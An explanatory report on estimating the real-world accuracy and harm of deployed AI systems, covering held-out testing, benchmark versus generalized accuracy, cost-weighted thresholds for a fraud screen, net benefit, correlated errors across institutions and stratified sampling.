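# Measuring the accuracy of deployed AI systems beyond test-set benchmarks

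## What a test-set accuracy figure measures

The accuracy of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the share of cases it gets right. Developers usually measure it on a held-out test set, which consists of cases with known answers that they keep from the system while they build it. An X-ray program might classify 93.5% of its test images correctly, and a language model (a system that writes text in reply to text, such as ChatGPT) might answer 80% of a set of exam questions correctly. Research papers and product announcements give such figures as evidence that a system works, and buyers and regulators often begin their assessments with them.

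Someone deciding whether to release, buy or switch off an AI system needs to estimate how much harm its errors will do in use, which test-set accuracy does not measure. Once deployed, the system may handle millions of cases, some of them from people unlike anyone in the test set. Staff may trust it too readily, and criminals may try to fool it. Accuracy is still a sensible place to begin, because most of the later calculations use an error rate, and the reliability of that rate depends on the test that produced it.

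### Training data, held-out data and the same-source assumption

Most AI systems now in use learn from examples. An algorithm adjusts the system's internal numbers, often billions of them, until its outputs come close to the known answers in the training data. A large enough system can memorise those answers, so it can score well on the training data and still fail on other data. Developers therefore set part of the data aside before training and score the finished system only on that part.

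The holdout method uses a system's average error on a test set to estimate its average error over an unlimited supply of new cases. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, a philosophical study of what test scores can support, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) give three conditions that together make this estimate sound: the test cases are independent of the system, they are independent draws from one fixed source, and there are enough of them.

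The effect of test-set size on a score's precision is easy to calculate. If a system's true accuracy is a, and the test has n independent cases, the standard error of the score is the square root of a(1 − a)/n. For a score of 93.5% on 1,000 images, the 95% confidence interval (a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated tests) runs from about 92% to 95%. For the same score on 100 images, it would run from about 89% to 98%.

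Keeping a test set independent of the system used to be a matter of discipline, but for language models that independence has become hard to establish. Moritz Hardt recounts in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that statisticians recommended locking test sets away, but machine-learning researchers put theirs on the internet. Language models train on huge quantities of web text, so a model's training data may include the test questions or close variants of them. The *AITE Overview* from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, describes one remedy. In NIST's Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), outside organisations submit private datasets and developers submit models. NIST runs the models on the data in a closed environment, which keeps the test cases out of anyone's training data.

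The remaining condition, that test cases and future cases are drawn independently from the same source, matters most for systems in use. Statisticians call such cases "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed. Suppose a hospital's engineers pick a random tenth of its X-ray archive as the test set. The score is then a fair guide to accuracy on other images from that archive, and probably on next week's patients. It is a much weaker guide to accuracy at a hospital with different scanners and older patients. Test cases can also fail to be independent of each other, since ten images of one patient are not ten separate trials.

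Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that no one can test the assumption directly from the test set, but there is evidence that small differences in data can break it. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled web photographs, was for years the main test of image recognition. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new version, following the original collection procedure as closely as they could, and re-tested well-known models on it. The models' accuracy fell by about 11% to 14%, although their ranking stayed the same. Recht's team blamed small differences in how the two sets of photographs were collected, rather than years of tuning models to the old test images, because tuning should have made the drop larger for newer, more accurate models, and it was smaller. A real workplace presumably differs from the test set more than a deliberate copy does, so it could shift the score further.

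### The four outcomes of a yes/no decision

Many deployed systems make yes/no decisions, such as whether to flag an image or let a person in. Each decision has four possible outcomes. In the invented example below, a program checks 1,000 test X-rays for pneumonia, 100 of which show the disease.

| | Program flags pneumonia | Program does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Patient has pneumonia | True positive: 80 | False negative (a miss): 20 |
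| Patient does not have it | False positive (a false alarm): 45 | True negative: 855 |

Four measures come straight from these cells.

- Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right: (80 + 855) / 1,000, or 93.5%.
- Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the program catches: 80 / 100, or 80%.
- Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it correctly leaves alone: 855 / 900, or 95%.
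- Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are right: 80 / 125, or 64%.

A different program could also score 93.5% by catching only 35 of the 100 pneumonia cases and raising no false alarms, which would give it a sensitivity of 35% and a specificity of 100%. A doctor would use the two programs very differently, even though their accuracy is the same. Often they are the same program at two settings. The software computes a score for each image, and someone chooses the score at which it raises a flag. A lower cut-off catches more cases but raises more false alarms.

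Positive predictive value also depends on the base rate, which is how common the condition is among the cases the system sees. The test set above has a base rate of 10%. In a population where pneumonia is rarer, a much larger proportion of the program's flags could be false alarms, even if its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

All four measures also treat the test-set labels as correct. But the people who label the data make mistakes, and some cases have no single right answer. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an estimate that about 20% of ImageNet's pictures have more than one plausible label, though the dataset allows only one per picture.

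### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

A benchmark is a test set that many developers share, with fixed questions and an agreed way of scoring. Accuracy figures for language models usually come from benchmarks. A benchmark percentage can stand for two different quantities. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published in February as AI 800-3, formally separates them. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is expected performance on the wider universe of similar questions.

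Benchmark accuracy (the score on a fixed set of questions) and generalized accuracy (the expected score across all the questions that could have been written) can have the same best estimate but very different uncertainty. Suppose a model always gives the same answer to the same question and gets 160 of 200 questions right. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, with no uncertainty, because running the test again would give the same score. But the 200 questions are a small selection from all the possible ones, and a different selection could have given a different score. If they are treated as a random sample, the estimate of generalized accuracy ranges from about 74% to 86%.

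Real language models usually pick their words partly at random, so they may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Let p be the chance that the model answers a given question correctly. If an evaluator asks n questions k times each, the variance of the average score is:

- as an estimate of benchmark accuracy, W/(nk)
- as an estimate of generalized accuracy, B/n + W/(nk)

Here W is the average of p(1 − p), which reflects the model's inconsistency on the same question, and B is the variance of p across questions. Generalized accuracy needs the wider interval because of the extra term B/n. Asking the same questions again shrinks only the W term, so the evaluator has to write more questions to shrink B/n.

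Keller and colleagues tried their methods on 22 leading language models and three common benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a test in several languages). NIST's summary of the study, *New Report*, shows the intervals for GPQA-Diamond. They are wider for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy, and some pairs of models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

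Suppose one model correctly answers 160 of the 200 questions in a benchmark, another correctly answers 168, and both give the same answers every time they are tested. The second model is certainly better on this benchmark. But suppose it got 20 questions right that the first model missed, and missed 12 that the first got right. If the two models were equally good on questions of this kind, a split at least that uneven would still occur about one time in five. A buyer who pays extra for the four-point lead may therefore be paying for a difference that arose by chance from the selection of questions.

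The usual error bar, the standard deviation of the question scores divided by the square root of the number of questions, is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. Evaluators who report it without comment are therefore giving the uncertainty in generalized accuracy, perhaps without having chosen to. Keller and colleagues also fit a generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, this kind of regression estimates an ability for each language model and a difficulty for each question, and treats the difficulties as draws from a wider population. Their model gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy with narrower intervals, but it required more assumptions about the data.

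The same analysis can separate variation within each question (W) from variation between questions (B), and two tasks in BIG-Bench Hard show why this is useful. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. On the penguin task, the models were more consistent on each question, and the questions differed more from one another. Errors there tend to fall on particular questions, so a tester may be able to identify those questions. On the fallacies task, a correct answer is weaker evidence that the model will answer the same question correctly again.

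Which of the two accuracies to report depends on how the reader will use the figure. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) recommends the fixed-question target for reporting a score on a published benchmark, comparing two models on the same problems or auditing a fixed collection. The wider target, generalized accuracy, is right when the problems stand in for a population of tasks, as they nearly always do in decisions about deployment. Even generalized accuracy is not enough for those decisions, because it covers only questions like the benchmark's. The cases, users and conditions that the system meets in deployment may be quite different, and widening the interval to account for the sampling of questions does not allow for that difference.

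### What held-out testing does well

Held-out testing is still useful despite these limits. Once someone has labelled the cases, scoring another system takes little more than computer time. Hardt mentions that more than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a single set of small images of things such as frogs, trucks and ships. Anyone with the same system and the same cases can also check the score.

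Scoring systems on the same test set also makes them comparable, which is why the method spread. By the 1980s the US defence research agency DARPA had funded ambitious AI projects for years with no good way to tell whether they were making progress. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how it responded by setting common tasks, handing out common training data and scoring all participants on data they had not seen. ImageNet later worked in the same way, and the best reported error rate on it fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. The later programs were clearly better than the earlier ones, whatever their error rates on photographs from elsewhere.

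### From accuracy to risk

Safety engineers start from harm. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for writers of safety standards, defines risk as a combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Many international product standards descend from it, according to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), and the European Union's AI Act has almost the same wording. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) observes that "probability" means little until someone specifies the event. For example, a system that fails once in 100,000 uses is very unlikely to fail on any given use, but over a million uses a year it will fail about ten times.

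It therefore helps to count the uses separately. Workplace safety assessments have done this since 1976, when Kinney devised a method that multiplies scores for probability, exposure and consequence. *Risk assessment of firefighting job using hybrid SWARA-ARAS methods in fuzzy environment* gives the scales. An accident that is "unusual but possible" scores 3 for probability, continuous exposure scores 10 and a death scores 15, for a product of 450. Above 400, the advice is to consider stopping the work. If workers face the same danger only once a week, exposure scores 3 and the product drops to 135, which calls for correction but not a halt. Because the scores are points from a table, the product ranks dangers but does not predict the number of injuries.

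With measured quantities in place of points, the same multiplication gives an expected amount of harm:

risk = exposure × failure probability × severity

Exposure is the number of times in a given period that the system is in a situation where it could fail. Failure probability is the chance that it fails in one such situation, and severity is how much harm one failure does. If a system is used a million times a year, fails once in 100,000 uses and causes a loss of €200 per failure, multiplying the three gives an expected loss of €2,000 a year. Where a system can fail in several ways, the evaluator calculates the harm from each separately and adds the results. Not everyone would use multiplication for every harm. Gasiola and colleagues read the AI Act as putting severity first, and some legal scholars doubt that anyone can sensibly put a number on a violated fundamental right.

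An accuracy figure measures how often a system fails on test items, but not how often such requests occur in real use or how severe the failures are. Safety tests often have the same limitation. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 79% relied mainly or wholly on pass/fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels they used. As a first fix, the paper suggests multiplying each failure rate by how often that kind of request occurs in real use.

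Pre-deployment tests are a poor guide to usefulness or risk in the real world, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) put it in the *International AI Safety Report*, and a good part of the reason is what an accuracy figure leaves out:

- It includes neither the number of cases the system will handle nor the cost of each kind of error.
- It holds for cases from the same source as the test set, and the deployment population may come from another.
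- A failure that occurs once in a million cases will probably not occur at all in a test of a few thousand.
- The test usually scores a model by itself, whereas in use people act on its outputs or overrule them, and other software feeds it and passes its answers on.
- Test cases stay as they are, while attackers keep searching for the inputs that make the system fail.

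## Converting an error rate into expected harm

An evaluator converts an error rate into expected harm by first defining what counts as an error, then quantifying exposure and severity. A hypothetical program that screens payments for fraud is simple enough to work through in full.

A bank handles 10 million payments a day, and 1 in 1,000 of them is fraudulent. Its program holds back suspicious payments until someone has checked them. The program has a sensitivity of 95%, so it catches 95 of every 100 frauds, and a specificity of 99%, so it lets through 99 of every 100 honest payments.

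Even "fraudulent" needs a definition. Suppose a caller pretends to be a police officer and talks a customer into sending €3,000 to a stranger. One bank might label the payment honest because the customer approved it, and another might label it fraudulent, so the same program could have a different sensitivity at each bank. This example assumes that the bank has settled its definition. An error is then either a miss (a fraud that the program lets through) or a false alarm (an honest payment that it holds back).

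### Base rates and false alarms

On an average day the bank handles 10,000 frauds and 9,990,000 honest payments. The program catches 9,500 of the frauds and misses 500. It also holds back 99,900 honest payments, or 1% of them, as false alarms. In total, it makes the correct decision on 9,899,600 of the 10 million payments, an accuracy of 99.0%.

Of its 109,400 alarms, only 9,500 are right, so its positive predictive value is 8.7%. In general, with a base rate π:

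positive predictive value = (sensitivity × π) / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)]

The program wrongly flags only a small share of honest payments, but there are 999 honest payments for every fraud, so false alarms far outnumber correct ones.

Because frauds are rare, a developer might well add extra ones to the test set. If half the test cases were frauds, the same program would be 97.0% accurate, and 99.0% of its alarms would be right. In real use, its accuracy would be two points higher, but only 8.7% of its alarms would be right. A buyer who saw only the accuracy figures would think the program did slightly better in use than in the test.

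A program that never flagged anything would beat both scores. It would be wrong only about the 10,000 frauds, which gives it an accuracy of 99.9%.

### Unequal costs and the choice of threshold

Accuracy ranks the useless program first because it counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) set out the algebra in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* and argue that the two are rarely equal in practice. In prostate cancer screening, for example, a miss can lead to a death, and a false alarm can lead to needless treatment that causes erectile dysfunction. They also used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure for yes/no classifiers at two of them, one on machine learning and one on fairness and accountability.

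Suppose a missed fraud costs the bank €200, and a false alarm costs €2 in staff time and customer annoyance. The expected cost of a day's errors is then:

misses × €200 + false alarms × €2

For the program as described, this comes to €299,800, compared with €2 million with no screening. The table also includes a stricter setting, where the program needs stronger evidence to flag a payment and has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%. The last column shows the cost if each false alarm costs €20 instead.

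| Policy | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Daily cost at €2 per false alarm | Daily cost at €20 per false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 10,000 | 0 | 99.90% | €2.00 million | €2.00 million |
| Stricter setting | 2,000 | 9,990 | 99.88% | €0.42 million | €0.60 million |
| Program as described | 500 | 99,900 | 99.00% | €0.30 million | €2.10 million |
| Flag everything | 0 | 9,990,000 | 0.10% | €19.98 million | €199.80 million |

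At €2 per false alarm, among the first three policies, the less accurate ones cost less. At €20, the program as described costs slightly more than no screening, and the stricter setting costs the least of the four.

The €200 should be the average loss on the frauds the program misses, which may differ from the average loss on all frauds. If a program caught thousands of small card frauds but missed the large transfers, it would have high sensitivity and the bank would still lose a lot of money.

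The best threshold follows from the two costs. Let p be the probability that a given payment is fraudulent, m the cost of a miss and a the cost of a false alarm. Letting the payment through has an expected cost of p × m, and holding it back has an expected cost of (1 − p) × a. Holding it back is cheaper when

p > a / (a + m)

If a false alarm costs €2 and a missed fraud costs €200, the bank should hold any payment with more than about a 1% chance of being fraudulent. If a false alarm costs €20, the threshold rises to about 9.1%. The program loses money at that cost because only 8.7% of its alarms are correct.

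Doctors use the same reasoning, but they often start from the threshold and work back to the relative harm of each kind of error. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a program that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often recommend advanced surgery when this chance is at least 10%. That threshold implies they will accept up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one that a patient needs. The program's developers consulted clinicians in several countries, who suggested thresholds from 5% (19 unnecessary operations for each necessary one) to 40% (three for every two).

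The rule also requires calibrated probabilities. Of the payments that the program gives a 1% chance of fraud, about 1 in 100 should be fraudulent. AUROC, a popular measure of how well a program ranks positive cases above negative ones, cannot detect bad calibration. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged, but the program would then advise against advanced surgery even for women at extremely high risk.

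### Net benefit

Medical statisticians combine the threshold and the error counts in a measure called net benefit. For a threshold t and n cases:

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

The factor t / (1 − t) is the number of true positives needed to offset one false positive. At the bank's 1% threshold it is 1/100, so 99,900 false alarms offset 999 of the 9,500 frauds caught. The program is worth as much as one that caught 8,501 frauds and raised no false alarms. Dividing by 10 million payments gives a net benefit of 0.00085. At the threshold for false alarms that cost €20 each, the factor is 1/10. The net benefit is then negative, because the false alarms offset 9,990 frauds, more than the program catches.

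Net benefit is easier to interpret in a clinic, where diseases are usually much more common than fraud is at the bank. According to *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025), a net benefit 0.01 higher is equivalent to finding one more true case per 100 patients with no extra false positives.

A program also has to have a higher net benefit than two policies that need no program, treating everyone and treating no one. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) describes the usual convention of subtracting the better policy's net benefit from the program's. If the result is negative at some threshold, statisticians call the program clinically harmful, since doctors using that threshold would do better without it. A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, so doctors who weigh the errors differently can each find the net benefit at their own threshold.

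Sometimes the evaluator knows only a range for the costs. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1). It equals the expected cost averaged over every possible cost ratio, if the user always picks the best threshold for each ratio. But that average includes ratios that no doctor would accept. Flores and colleagues derive a version that averages only over a plausible range of thresholds, such as 5% to 20%.

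These methods treat each decision separately. If the bank's staff could check only 5,000 payments a day, that limit would determine the threshold, and the bank would want to know how many of the 5,000 most suspicious payments were fraudulent.

### Weighting a language model's failures by how often they arise

A chatbot can fail in many more ways than a payment screen, and some of the requests that trigger those failures are far more common than others. Yu and colleagues, who suggest weighting failure rates by real use, do it with this formula:

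estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

The refusal rate is the share of harmful test requests that the model declines to answer. Prevalence is the share of real requests that fall into the same category. One example uses refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, a model from early 2024, from the AIR 2024 benchmark. It takes prevalences from WildChat, a collection of about a million real exchanges between people and chatbots.

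| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Estimated frequency (recomputed) | Per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9.0 × 10⁻³ | 9,000 |

Two results in the paper's version of this table do not follow from its formula. Yu and colleagues print 1.15 × 10⁻² for violence and extremism and 1.2 × 10⁻³ for sexual content, but the rates they print beside these results give about 1.5 × 10⁻³ and 9.0 × 10⁻³. They seem to have mixed up two rows, because the appendix gives the two refusal rates the other way round. The appendix's rates give 1.2 × 10⁻³ for violence and extremism and 1.15 × 10⁻² for sexual content, so sexual content is the more frequent failure with either set of rates.

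In the benchmark, the model failed on sexual content about seven times as often as on self-harm, but weighting by real use raises the estimated ratio to about 800. Both inputs are approximate. The formula counts AIR 2024's middle score, meant for ambiguous answers, as a failure. WildChat's users may differ from those of any particular product, and their requests may be easier or harder to refuse than the benchmark's.

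Two models with the same failure rate can also produce very different numbers of failures if one is used more. Yu and colleagues tested chatbots on conversations with US teenagers about mental health. In scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury, gpt-5.6-sol and claude-sonnet-5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. But the paper estimates about 46,200 such interactions a month for the first model and 2,300 for the second. This 20-fold difference comes from their platforms' shares of users (59% and 3%).

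### From a failure rate to a sum of money

Yu and colleagues go a step further and estimate what one kind of failure might cost a company in a year. They imagine a chatbot platform with 1,000 daily users, and they ask how much it should expect to pay because users trick its model into reproducing copyrighted text. The model is GPT-4 Turbo, and the estimate is a chain of multiplications:

1. The platform's users send about 3.65 million queries a year.
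2. About 1% of these use a known jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's safety training), which makes 36,500.
3. The model gives in to about 0.6% of such prompts when they ask for copyrighted material, which makes about 219 infringing answers.
4. About 0.2% of infringements lead to a lawsuit, which makes 0.44 lawsuits a year.
5. A typical award is $31,591, which brings the expected cost to about $14,000 a year.

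Yu and colleagues round the factors to powers of ten and get $10,000. They present the result as an illustration, and some of the steps are weak. In the second step, they count every jailbreak as an attempt to get copyrighted text, because no one has measured the actual share. This raises the estimate, while leaving out people who ask for the text without a jailbreak lowers it. The 0.2% is the number of federal copyright cases filed in a year (3,944) divided by the number of takedown notices (about 2 million), few of which would have concerned chatbots.

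Yu and colleagues averaged the awards on a logarithmic scale, which gives a typical award. An expected cost needs the ordinary average, which a few huge awards can pull far higher. Yu and colleagues put the level two standard deviations above the typical award at about $2.9 million. If the awards follow a log-normal distribution with that spread, their ordinary average is about $400,000, and the expected cost rises to roughly $180,000 a year.

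### When many institutions share the same errors

Expected costs add up across institutions. If 20 banks each expect to lose €100,000 a day to missed frauds, together they expect to lose €2 million a day, whether or not their programs make the same mistakes. But shared mistakes change who is harmed and whether the losses happen at the same time.

Suppose three banks each wrongly refuse an account to 1% of honest applicants, and the same 10 million honest people apply to all three. The banks will make 300,000 wrongful refusals in total, however their errors overlap. If the errors are independent, about 10 people will be refused by all three and left without an account. If the banks use the same model on the same data, 100,000 people will be.

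Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that when many decision-makers rely on one algorithm, their decisions can be worse overall even if that algorithm is more accurate than the alternatives for each of them alone. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) introduced the term "outcome homogenization" for the effect on individuals, who may get a bad result from every decision-maker. In its experiments, sharing training data reliably made outcomes more alike, but results were mixed for systems built on the same general-purpose model.

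Commercial products show the effect. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined 11 datasets, each run through three companies' systems for recognising speech, facial expressions or the sentiment of a text. On one set of spoken digits, the three systems had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If their errors were independent, all three would fail on about 2.7% of recordings, but they all failed on 12.9%. When one company improved its system, only about 10% of the newly correct answers were on cases that both rivals got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of the errors it could have fixed.

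Evidence from real job applications is harder to interpret. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana et al., 2026) analyzes 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that all used screening models from one vendor, pymetrics. Among people who applied for four positions, the models rejected 10% every time. If the decisions had been independent, the average rejection rate of 41.8% implies that about 3% would have been rejected every time. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% were rejected every time, though there were only 522 such applicants. At every number of applications, the share rejected every time was higher than independent decisions would produce.

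For comparison, the same researchers reanalysed an experiment that had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, and found that rejections coincided about as often as chance predicts. However, the experimenters had designed the fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in how well they suit the jobs, so some would be rejected repeatedly even by employers that didn't share a vendor. The comparison therefore probably overstates how much the vendor contributed to the excess of coinciding rejections.

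Language models from different companies also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. In a simulated job market, 20 firms each picked a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been random and independent. Some of them may have been poor matches for the job.

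Later studies also found strong overlap between models' errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

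Multiplying the two models' error rates therefore doesn't reliably estimate how often errors will get past a second model used as a check. In the Colombian study, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Shared errors can also distort testing, because evaluators often use one language model to grade another, and a grader that makes the same mistake as the model will mark the wrong answer as right. Kim and colleagues found that graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the grader's own company.

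*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) disputes the claim that shared algorithms exclude more people. It argues that if the number of jobs is fixed, the number of people left without one is fixed too. When one firm hires its first choice, the next firm moves on to the runner-up, even if both use the same ranking. The argument is sound when the number of places is fixed, although a shared algorithm may still change who misses out. It is much weaker for bank accounts, payments and identity checks, where an institution accepts everyone who passes a threshold and refusing one person does not open a place for another.

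Shared errors also make losses bunch together in time. If n banks have daily losses with the same standard deviation σ, and each pair of banks has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their total loss is

nσ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For 20 banks with independent losses, the standard deviation of the total is about 4.5σ. With a correlation of 0.5, it rises to about 14.5σ, so a regulator or an insurer would have to hold far more in reserve even though the expected loss is the same.

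Correlations between pairs of models' errors can understate how often all the models fail at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 language models, from small ones to the strongest available. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), about 2.5 times the rate predicted from the pairwise correlations. With only 17 such problems, the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.7 to 3.4, and some of the 17 may reflect mistakes in the answer key rather than real failures. An evaluator who wants to know how often every available system fails the same person should count those cases directly.

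### Which conclusions survive a tenfold error

Many of the costs and frequencies in these calculations are little better than guesses. Some safety researchers object to the whole approach because AI failures often come from interactions between people, organisations and software, and have no steady rate. Yu and colleagues reply that nuclear and aviation engineers face the same difficulty. Those engineers treat their estimates as incomplete and use them to compare orders of magnitude and find the largest sources of risk.

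Whether a rough estimate is good enough depends on the conclusion it is used to support. One way to check is to work out how far the estimate would have to move to reverse that conclusion. For example, the program as described is better than no screen as long as a miss costs more than about 10.5 times as much as a false alarm. The bank estimates that a miss costs 100 times as much, so the conclusion holds unless that estimate is more than about 9.5 times too high. The table applies the same check to other conclusions from this section.

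| Conclusion | Error needed to reverse it | Survives a tenfold error? |
|---|---|---|
| The stricter setting is better than no screen | 80-fold | Yes |
| The program as described is better than no screen | 9.5-fold | No |
| The program as described is better than the stricter setting | 1.7-fold | No |
| Claude 3 Haiku gives harmful sexual answers more often than harmful self-harm answers | About 800-fold | Yes |
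| It gives harmful sexual answers more often than violent or extremist ones | About 6-fold | No |

The bank can thus be confident that some screening is worthwhile, but it needs much better cost figures to choose a setting. It would gain more from measuring what a false alarm costs, perhaps by timing the staff who check held payments and counting the customers who leave, than from measuring accuracy to another decimal place.

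Sexual answers are 800 times as frequent as harmful answers about self-harm, but self-harm is the larger risk if one harmful answer about it does more than 800 times as much damage as one sexual answer. Many people would accept such a ratio, since the self-harm answer might contribute to a death and the sexual answer might be an explicit story. Although the ranking by frequency is secure, which category does more harm depends almost entirely on a judgement about severity.

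Long chains of estimates are weaker still, because their errors multiply. In the copyright example, a company would know its own traffic and could measure the model's failure rate, but the prevalence of the requests, the chance of a lawsuit and the size of the award would remain uncertain. If each of these three could be wrong by a factor of 10 in either direction, and the errors are independent, the final estimate could be wrong by a factor of about 54. A central estimate of $14,000 a year would then have a range of about $260 to $760,000. With that range, the company could justify rejecting a $5 million filter whose only purpose was to prevent these lawsuits, but it could not tell whether a $50,000 filter was worth buying. For rare and severe failures, the failure rate may be the least certain factor, because a test in which none occurred gives only an upper limit.

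## Testing on the cases the system will meet

The bank can rely on its fraud program's sensitivity of 95% and specificity of 99% only if its own payments resemble the ones in the test. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases in a test and the cases a system meets in use.

Shift takes several forms. The mix of cases may differ, for example if the bank's customers make more transfers by telephone than the customers in the test data did. The base rate may differ, as it does when a developer fills half the test set with frauds. The correct answer for the same features may also change. For example, large payments to new accounts might nearly always be honest until a gang begins talking customers into making them.

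An evaluator can correct for a different mix of cases by reweighting the results. If sensitivity and specificity have stayed the same, the evaluator can also correct for a different base rate by using the formula for positive predictive value. Neither correction helps when the features have changed meaning, so the evaluator then needs recent cases with known answers from the place where the system will be used.

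### Drawing the sample

Sampling starts with a written description of the deployment population, covering whose cases they are, where and when they arise, what equipment records them and what counts as a right answer. The bank would include every payment its customers make by card, in its app or by telephone over a full year, since fraud before Christmas may differ from fraud in March. A hospital would list its sites, wards and scanner models. The description should also include cases the system can't process, such as blurred scans, because staff will still have to deal with them and leaving them out of the test makes the system look better than it is.

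The log of past cases is the easiest source of test cases, but it contains the right answer only if someone found it out. The bank knows about the frauds that its old screen caught and those that customers reported. Any fraud that nobody noticed is logged as an honest payment, so a program that misses it is scored as correct. Checking unflagged payments by hand would find some of these frauds, but slowly, because at the program's stated rates only about one unflagged payment in 20,000 is a fraud.

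In a silent trial, the system scores live cases while staff work as usual without seeing its output. This tests the system on the real data feed, including late and missing entries, and its output cannot influence the answers that the evaluator later treats as correct. The bank would have to wait some weeks before measuring the system's accuracy, because customers take time to notice fraud. Measuring how staff respond to alerts requires a separate test.

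### Strata, weights and minimum results

A purely random sample contains few cases from small groups, where the system may do worst. Evaluators therefore divide the population into strata, such as sites, patient groups or types of equipment, and sample each separately. Suppose the bank does this by payment channel and the true figures are as follows.

| Channel | Frauds per day | Caught | Sensitivity | Random sample of 2,000 frauds | Stratified sample of 2,000 frauds |
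|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card | 9,000 | 8,820 | 98% | 1,800 | 1,000 |
| App transfer | 600 | 480 | 80% | 120 | 500 |
| Telephone transfer | 400 | 200 | 50% | 80 | 500 |
| All | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95% | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The program still catches 95% of frauds overall, but it misses half of those in telephone transfers, which account for 4% of all frauds and 40% of the missed ones.

A random sample of 2,000 frauds would include only about 80 telephone transfers, and the 95% confidence interval for their sensitivity would be about 11 percentage points either side of the estimate. With 500 of them, the margin shrinks to about 4 points. The cost of oversampling is that the raw average no longer describes the bank. In the stratified sample the program catches 1,630 of 2,000 frauds, or 81.5%. To recover the overall figure, the evaluator weights each stratum's result by its share of real frauds:

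overall sensitivity = (0.90 × 98%) + (0.06 × 80%) + (0.04 × 50%) = 95%

The standard error of the overall figure is the square root of the sum of w²p(1 − p)/n over the strata, where w is a stratum's weight, p its sensitivity and n its number of test cases. Here that gives a margin of error of about 0.8 points, slightly smaller than the 1.0 points from a random sample of the same size. The bank also learns far more about telephone transfers.

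The bank also needs a minimum result for each stratum, and it should set the minimum before seeing the scores so that they can't influence the choice. Suppose it requires a sensitivity of 75% in every channel and passes a channel only if the whole confidence interval is above that. App transfers pass, with an interval from about 76% to 84%. With the random sample's 120 cases, the interval would have run from 73% to 87%, which is inconclusive. Telephone transfers clearly fail. The bank could release the program for cards and the app and keep checking telephone transfers by hand.

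The more strata an evaluator tests, the more are likely to fail by chance. If the system is accurate enough on all 20 strata, but each has a 5% chance of failing anyway, at least one will fail about 64% of the time. The evaluator should therefore retest a failed stratum on new cases before anyone rebuilds the system.

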